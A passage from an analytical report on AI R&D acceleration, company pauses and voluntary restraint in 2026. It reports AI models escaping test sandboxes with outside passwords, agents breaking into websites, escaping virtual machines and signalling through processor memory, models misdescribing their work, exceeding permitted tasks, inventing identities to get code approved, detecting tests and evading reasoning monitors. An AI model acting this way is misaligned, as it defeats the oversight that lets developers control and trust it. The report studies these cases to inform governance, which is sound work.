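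Misuse by customers and by thieves of their accounts has probably caused more known damage than accidents in testing. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all described models acting in unplanned or forbidden ways during tests since July, in some cases breaking into websites, without significant consequences so far. Meanwhile, one activist with stolen API keys broke into at least 14 political and media organisations, and criminals have used models for extortion. The claim that the main dangers arise before release is mostly a forecast about stronger models.

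Training can reduce these accidents. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

That is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still more than 55 escapes, and a company that runs a thousand agents at once needs a far lower rate. The result is also less reassuring because the 5.2 models were more likely than other recent Claude models to say they suspected a test. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

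### How much AI speeds up AI research

Outsiders can learn of an accident when a victim complains, but they may see no sign that a company is using AI to develop AI faster until it releases the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers wrote about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. That figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to the company, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better models.

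METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the effect. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records on training, staffing and the scores of unreleased models. They relied only on these sources and didn't try the unreleased models. METR took no payment but got free use of Claude.

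The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to the company's models from before October 2025 and another to those since. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing that scores now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies a rise of about 15 a year before October 2025.

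The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Most of the team settled on about two for tasks with clear answers, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

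METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from training compute growing faster. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. AI mostly helps researchers and doesn't yet replace them. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

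In informal polls, where staff voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, offers an explanation of how that could fit with a company that is only twice as fast. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) treats progress as the combined effect of more training compute and better methods. Suppose compute supplied a share s of the original progress and keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, methods must improve k times as fast, where

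s + k(1 − s) = 2, so k = (2 − s) / (1 − s).

If compute supplied a third of the progress, k is 2.5, and if it supplied half, k is 3. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, it has to do so by a factor of k squared, or about 6 to 9. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster.

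This roughly agrees with the staff's 12, but the agreement isn't strong evidence, since METR considered the polls very weak and Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumptions. If researchers' work counted for only a third, the same calculation would give 16 to 27 times. The calculation still shows that a huge gain for each researcher can produce a much smaller gain for the company.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched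 his own.

The estimate covers only one company. Google may be experiencing something similar, though nobody outside the company has measured it. Freedom Bunker reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

### The gap between internal and released models

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic finished training three models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, training ended in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is a variant of Model 3. So Anthropic had the underlying model between six weeks and three months before outsiders did, and by release day it already had a stronger one.

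Internal and public versions of the same model also differ, by a smaller amount. dprkay noticed that two internal versions in METR's chart scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate. That estimate is based on one forum member's reading of a chart and doesn't include the wait before release.

Someone who sees only released models can easily misjudge the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 because it included newer models that were not yet on sale.

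### Anthropic's judgment on its own threshold

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for this danger. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. An estimate of 1.9, with a wide margin of error, is very close to that threshold.

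In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that it had exceeded that factor overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

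Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A 10 November filing for the company's share sale says Anthropic *has* met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

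thezvi finds the first judgment unconvincing. The system card itself estimates progress at 1.88 times the old rate, and when Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. That is a good reason not to be confident. But Anthropic's claim was about how much the internal use of AI adds, and 1.88 includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.88, as METR guesses, it speeds progress up by about 1.7 times. The company's answer therefore looks reasonable for AI's own contribution and much weaker for the total, which is what the threshold measures in Cotra's account.

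Anthropic also says in the filing that it has failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened, and may do so again. A rule that takes effect only once the company notices an acceleration could therefore come too late.

### What a delayed release does change

Holding back a release can slow development indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. How much it slows depends on how much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods. Suppose each once contributed 0.5 to Anthropic's rate of progress, and methods have since sped up to contribute 1.4, raising the total from 1 to 1.9. If lost sales cut the growth of compute by a fifth, the total falls to 1.8, or by about 5%. The true effect would be larger, because experiments also need chips, but it would arrive slowly, because companies order chips long in advance. The loss of revenue would also be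 only partial, since a restricted model still earns money.

A release also exposes a model to people who use it in ways its developer never considered. In June Anthropic dropped its covert weakening of Fable 5 within 48 hours of launch, and security workers have repeatedly reported that the filters blocked harmless requests. Outside use is more informative if models behave differently when a task looks like a test, because customers give them real work. But early release is a poor way to discover that a model will break into other people's computers. A limited release to varied, well-monitored users would provide some of the same information at less risk.

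The third drawback is that the public knows less about the newest models. On 30 November Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse, Freedom Bunker reports. If such a hold lasted three months while research continued at 29 points a year, Anthropic's internal models would move about seven points further ahead of anything outsiders could test. That is more than the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's delay to its next training run should reduce the gap, which is one reason to judge the two measures together.

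A company can inform the public about its internal models without releasing them by publishing their scores. The system card for Mythos 5.2 does this for one unnamed model, which thezvi takes to be Model 4. But scores are a poor substitute for access. They wouldn't have shown that a model would invent false identities to get its code approved.

### The limits on AI research in Fable 5.2

Anthropic tried to limit how much Fable 5.2, once released, could contribute to AI development elsewhere by holding back its gains in certain research skills during training. According to Help Net Security, these skills include writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently and improving the design of language models. Anthropic says that the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas, and that related skills such as programming over many steps are unaffected.

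This limit differs from a filter because it is in the weights. Fable and Mythos share those weights, so the limit can't be lifted for vetted customers, and someone who stole the weights or trained another model on the model's answers would not get the missing skill from them. This approach also avoids the secrecy of the June scheme.

However, the restriction leaves existing products on sale. A competitor can still use Opus 5.5 for chip programs and Fable 5.2 for the general programming that makes up much of AI research. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's work mainly by assisting people, and a good programming assistant does that even if it cannot redesign a language model. The restriction probably denies rivals some of the newest gains but leaves them most of the tools.

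The product's limits also restrain Anthropic very little. METR tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the released one, and the limits don't stop the company from using that version or its successor. A separate rule, Anthropic's 14-day wait, does restrain internal use. If every developer sold models that were weaker at AI research and kept the stronger ones, each would widen its advantage over universities and smaller companies, which is close to Apollo's second worry.

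thezvi suspects another motive, that Anthropic may have weakened the model to keep it below the threshold. The company's stated aim of not accelerating AI development elsewhere explains the same facts, and no published evidence decides between the two. A threshold that counts only the released version would nevertheless give a developer a reason to do what thezvi describes, so it makes more sense to apply it to the strongest version in internal use.

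### Outside evaluators and safety cases

Embedded evaluators of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit can examine development as it happens. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, a separate project that began earlier, show what such access might achieve. METR learned that the company's private estimate was closer to two than its public wording suggested, and it saw models that outsiders could not buy.

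The value of outside evaluation also depends heavily on the terms of access. An evaluator that can neither publish freely nor stop a training run mostly supplies information to the company that gave it access. In METR's project with Anthropic, the company could refuse individual requests and decide what METR published. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, and that Anthropic had offered one of its team a job during the project, which the person declined.

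A safety case requires the developer to show, through a structured argument supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long required such arguments for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Anthropic already writes something similar in the Mythos 5.2 system card, which reviews numbered claims about the risk of misalignment and records how the new model affects each one. Greater abilities had weakened some of the supporting claims, but Anthropic judged that its conclusions still held because it had more support for them than it needed. thezvi thinks this method is sensible but might leave an old argument in use too long, because each small change looks harmless by itself.

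That review accompanied a finished model. Requiring a review before training would cover the weeks in which the accidents and internal use occur, but the developer would have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer can make forecasts, and Anthropic shared some with METR. Suppose a company expects its next model to score 8 points higher on the index and has evidence that its sandboxes and monitoring would remain effective for a gain of up to 12 points. A regulator could approve the training run if the company agrees to test the model at intervals and stop if the gain exceeds 12 points. However, a dangerous skill might appear without much change in the overall score.

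| | Embedded evaluators | Safety case before training |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in testing | Can inspect the test environment and report a breach | Developer must show beforehand that its isolation and monitoring are good enough |
| Faster research through internal use | Can measure it from internal records | Developer must forecast it and say when it would stop |
| Theft of weights | Can check whether staff follow security rules | Developer must match its security to the model it expects to build |
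| Growing power of the developer | Can warn outsiders, if free to publish | Covers it only if the rules ask about internal use |
| Main weakness | The company controls access and publication | The evidence comes from earlier, weaker models |

Safety cases and independent evaluation would work better together, since a regulator reading a safety case has to rely on the developer's account of its own tests unless someone independent has seen them. Neither slows a company down unless someone has the authority to reject the case or act on the evaluators' findings. At present, the developer's management has that authority.

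## Whether developers keep to restraint when it is costly

Managers deciding whether to stop a training run have to consider how much they would lose if their competitors carried on. Game theory gives a rough idea of when a company would keep a promise to hold back despite that loss, and the record since 2023 offers some evidence of whether companies do.

### When a promise is worth keeping

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two companies will keep to restraint only if they care enough about the future. How much is enough depends on what a company can gain by cheating and how quickly the other notices. In an invented example, each company gets 7 per period if both hold back, 3 if both race, and 10 if it races alone. Each holds back until it sees the other racing, then races from then on.

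If a company values each period at a fraction d of the one before, keeping the promise is worth 7/(1 − d) in total. Breaking it is worth 10 now and 3 in every later period, or 10 + 3d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when

d ≥ (10 − 7) / (10 − 3) ≈ 0.43.

| Payoff for racing alone | Periods before the rival notices | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.76 |
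| 10 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.91 |

A developer that cheats unnoticed for three periods collects the higher payoff three times before the punishment starts, so in the third row d³, rather than d, must reach 3/7. Slow detection therefore weakens restraint about as much as doubling the prize does.

The fraction d reflects both patience and the chance that the game will continue. If a chief executive thinks there is a 30% chance in each period that somebody wins the race outright, d can't be above 0.7. Restraint then fails in every row but the first, even if the executive is perfectly patient.

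### A race that happens once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-off race to build AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by choosing less safety. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

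A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival to be as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly, by an amount x, raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of x in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

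s = µ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The formulas for all three versions give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the 60% to 20%. Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, though one who sees that the second team is far behind can be careful.

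To keep a promise in the repeated game, companies need to know whether their rivals are following the agreed safety practices. This is different from the information that makes Armstrong and colleagues' race worse, which is how good a rival's technology is. An outside evaluator could report on a company's safety practices without revealing how good its technology is. METR's October assessment of Anthropic did partly the opposite, because it revealed to every competitor how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

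The repeated game leaves out disasters, and the race leaves out promises because the companies never meet again afterwards. Neither model includes governments, courts or customers, and in both a company's only gain from being careful is a lower risk. A real company may also want to hold back an AI agent that exceeds its instructions because businesses wouldn't buy it, and its researchers can resign in protest. These omissions make both models underestimate restraint when a company gives up little by it, though probably not when it would lose the race.

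### The record since 2023

The table covers the main promises, retreats and acts of restraint. A promise has no rival's gain to report until keeping it costs something.

| Date | What happened | How long it lasted | What outsiders could check | Whether a rival gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House; nine more joined later | Until regulation covers the same issues | Only what companies chose to publish | Not applicable |
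| May 2024 | Sixteen developers promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks | No end date | Whether a framework exists | Not applicable |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Still in force | Both versions of the policy | The change was meant to prevent this |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused part of its training | Two weeks; longer for its largest run | OpenAI's own account | No clear sign |
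| August 2026 | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic's own account | No clear sign |
| September 2026 | Meta disclosed that it had delayed a Muse model | Not stated | Meta's own account | Unclear |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI paused frontier training | 11 days | OpenAI's own account | Anthropic released a model meanwhile |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days until its successor | That the model did not appear | Briefly, perhaps |
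| 29 September 2026 | Six companies signed the White House Accord | No end date | Whatever each company's auditor may publish | Not applicable |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next training run | At least six weeks | METR researchers have access | Too early to tell |

### Promises that cost little

The 2023 commitments covered measures such as testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and labelling AI-made content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

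The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst by far on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, but the company may still have kept it, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Companies have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights, and some of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, aren't mainly developers of frontier models. Wang and colleagues blame the low scores largely on the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor the companies and the wording was often vague. The July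 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built one had little to comply with.

Even a perfect score would have been little evidence that developers would pause, because publishing a list of a model's limitations takes a few days' work and doesn't help a competitor.

The Seoul commitments went further on paper. Developers promised to define what level of risk they considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Four more companies later signed. In March 2025, after the deadline for publishing frameworks, METR counted 12 companies that had done so. Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had reached them.

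The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI signed it with President Trump, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
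2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is better than the 2023 design because outsiders are supposed to check and someone senior is supposed to act. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass after very different tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the accord voluntary. NDTV Profit reports that Trump described it as "morally binding".

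None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its models. The signatories accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law, and promised to keep to them either way. It is too early to say whether they have kept that promise.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

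Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer who stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. This argument has some merit, because a company that is far ahead can delay the whole frontier by pausing and can spend its lead on safety work, whereas a company in third place mostly removes itself from the race. But a company that promises to pause only when it is ahead would pause only when it can do so without falling behind. The promise would not apply in a close race, where Armstrong and colleagues expect teams to cut the most corners.

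Other companies had already written conditions into their frameworks. Since April 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them, since these protections do much less good when only one company has them.

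A promise of this kind resembles the strategy in the repeated game, where each side holds back as long as the other does. That strategy works because both sides can see what happened and know in advance what counts as cheating. But under such a promise, each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. A company in a hurry could easily cite the weak safeguards that FAR.AI found on xAI's Grok 4.5 to justify lowering its own standards. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment is valuable because competitors and the public would at least know about it.

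Written policies have also been a poor guide to what companies do. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, although no promise required it to.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company responded after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

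Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused any work on the unreleased Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. Much of that work was still on hold on 18 August.

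OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A competitor that skipped this monitoring could do up to 20% more of the same work on the same chips all year, whereas a two-week halt takes up about 4% of a year.

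So monitoring may be the more expensive form of restraint, although the 20% doesn't apply to everything a developer's chips do. A company could also abandon monitoring much more quietly than a pause. Journalists would notice if OpenAI announced the end of a pause, but they couldn't tell if it started monitoring only 60% of its training runs.

The second pause was broader and began when a model in training found a way onto the internet. OpenAI gave the date as 20 September in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* says the pause lasted 11 days, which fits a 20 September start, so NDTV's date is probably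 an error.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents attack its research systems. It had already cut most of those systems' connections to the internet, keeping a few for tasks such as logging and checking passwords. The agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services, Business Standard reported. They also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them, and a way to pass messages to each other through a processor's temporary memory. OpenAI fixed what they found, so the pause had some benefit.

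OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training 22 days earlier. Until then, a competitor that wanted to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would have had to guess when the pause had ended. Outsiders also could not tell whether the restart was safe. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

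OpenAI now trains frontier models on stored copies of web pages, without access to the live internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the safety benefit of such a step would justify the burden for a company that took it alone. According to InfoCom, he reasoned that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require moving the researchers into them. OpenAI avoided the worst of this burden by building the stored copy.

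According to InfoCom, Anthropic had also begun limiting its newest models' access to the open internet, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The two fierce competitors adopted similar limits without any agreement, probably because both feared the same accident. This is more encouraging than either of the models above would predict. OpenAI will keep the limit until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards. The company can therefore end the restriction whenever it judges the time is right.

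Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. Zuckerberg disclosed in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down because companies already hold back when they have a reason to. But an outsider can't tell whether a company delayed a model for safety or because it wasn't ready.

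### How much the pauses cost

OpenAI's two general pauses add up to about 25 days. Amodei estimates the American lead over Chinese developers at six to twelve months, so the pauses used up between 7% and 14% of a lead that size. That is a real sacrifice, but 25 days is much less than the one or two extra years of safety work that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

The company was also under legal and political pressure at the time. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that Alabama had opened an investigation in August. Another break-in during those weeks could have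 done the company serious harm.

The pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer will stop for a few weeks after an embarrassing accident, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year because of a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk", but this leaves the decision to OpenAI, which would lose the most by stopping.

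### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it cancelled the release because the model did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes misdescribed what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

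On the eve of its conference for software developers, OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day. But the restraint applied only to deployment, so OpenAI didn't have to stop work. According to Asianet Newsable, the company kept the underlying model and planned to train it further.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks beyond the planned October release for a new Astra model. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra.

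OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2, which was then eight days old, on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. If the comparison is fair, whatever Anthropic gained from OpenAI's restraint didn't last long. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

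It is less clear that the delay fixed the problem. OpenAI reports in the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

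None of this proves that OpenAI lowered its standards, because the card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well be more honest than GPT-6.1, but an outsider would need the internal test results for GPT-6.1 to check. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to get harder, so he reads similar scores as a sign of falling behind.

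### What worked in other industries

Scientists appear to have kept a voluntary moratorium before, even though it delayed their own research. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium ended in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists agreed on stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for its grant holders the following year.

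The moratorium worked for reasons that mostly don't hold in AI. It covered a few kinds of experiment, and everyone knew that scientists would soon meet to reconsider it. Scientists competed to publish first, but hardly anyone had a product to sell. Most also relied on the same few public funders, who could easily punish anyone who broke it.

The chemical industry is a more discouraging example. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a programme of safety and environmental principles called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. They attributed this to the absence of penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The industry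 association later required members to get outside certification.

American nuclear operators did much better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams, including engineers from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant every couple of years. The institute shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives, and the operators' joint insurer uses them in setting premiums. The institute is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years, and after the shutdown it successfully pressed for a change of management.

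Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations *Hostages of Each Other*, because every operator knew that one more bad accident could end nuclear power in the United States. Operators also had little to gain from each other's failures, since most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers. AI developers share some of the danger, since OpenAI's accident brought political attention to the whole industry. But they compete for the same customers and investors, so when one developer pauses, its rivals have a chance to win them.

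Companies that make synthetic DNA are closer to AI developers in this respect. Since 2009 a consortium of them has voluntarily checked orders for dangerous sequences and asked who the customers are. Screening costs money, and a company outside the consortium can skip it and charge less. In 2023 MIT researchers placed test orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Careful suppliers don't protect anyone if the buyer can go elsewhere. FAR.AI makes the same argument about weakly guarded models.

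Voluntary restraint in these cases lasted when companies could inspect one another and someone could punish a bad result. It was also easier when the restraint was brief or the companies weren't direct competitors. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the inspecting. No one yet fills the role of the nuclear insurer, which makes a bad inspection expensive even when a company has broken no law. Large customers could fill that role by refusing to buy from a developer whose auditor reported serious problems, but only if they could see the auditor's findings.

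### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

A joint pause would solve the incentive problem, because no developer would fall behind the others, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually rule agreements to limit output illegal whatever the companies' intentions, and judge other agreements case by case. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and anyone who suffers a loss can sue for three times the amount.

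AI companies that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument that the Supreme Court rejected as an antitrust defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society, a group of American engineers, had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court reasoned that if competition in some trade is too dangerous, Congress has to make the exception to antitrust law.

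Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious when companies agree to go slowly. Such an agreement can protect the public from a dangerous product, but it can also spare the companies from having to make a better one. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research programme as cover for an agreement to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting it.

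A company can still lawfully pause on its own, as OpenAI did, even if it hopes that others will follow. Companies may also jointly ask the government for rules, and they can probably agree on how to test a model or report an accident, especially if smaller developers may take part. The legal risk rises as they get closer to agreeing on when and how much to train. Altman's public pledge to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is probably safe because it concerns inspection. If two companies publicly offered to delay training, each on the condition that the other did too, that would look much more like a deal.

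Antitrust law also makes cheating harder to detect. To verify a joint pause, each company would want to know what the others were training and when they planned to release it, which is the sort of information competitors aren't supposed to exchange. An outside body could collect it from all of them and report only whether each had complied. That would allow the quick detection that cooperation in a repeated game requires, without giving companies the knowledge of each other's work that worsens the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

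The president's signature on the White House Accord doesn't remove the antitrust problem. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that companies can't excuse an unlawful agreement by showing that officials knew of and approved it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but private parties can still sue. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. But the president would have to want a pause, and Trump has said he doesn't.

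## What law has done and could do

The Trump administration doesn't want a pause, but in June 2026 it used a power meant for controlling exports to make Anthropic withdraw a frontier model from every customer in the world. This took about a day. Most laws written specifically for AI are slower and milder. They mainly require developers to publish safety policies and report accidents, and hardly any limit training.

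### The suspension of Fable 5

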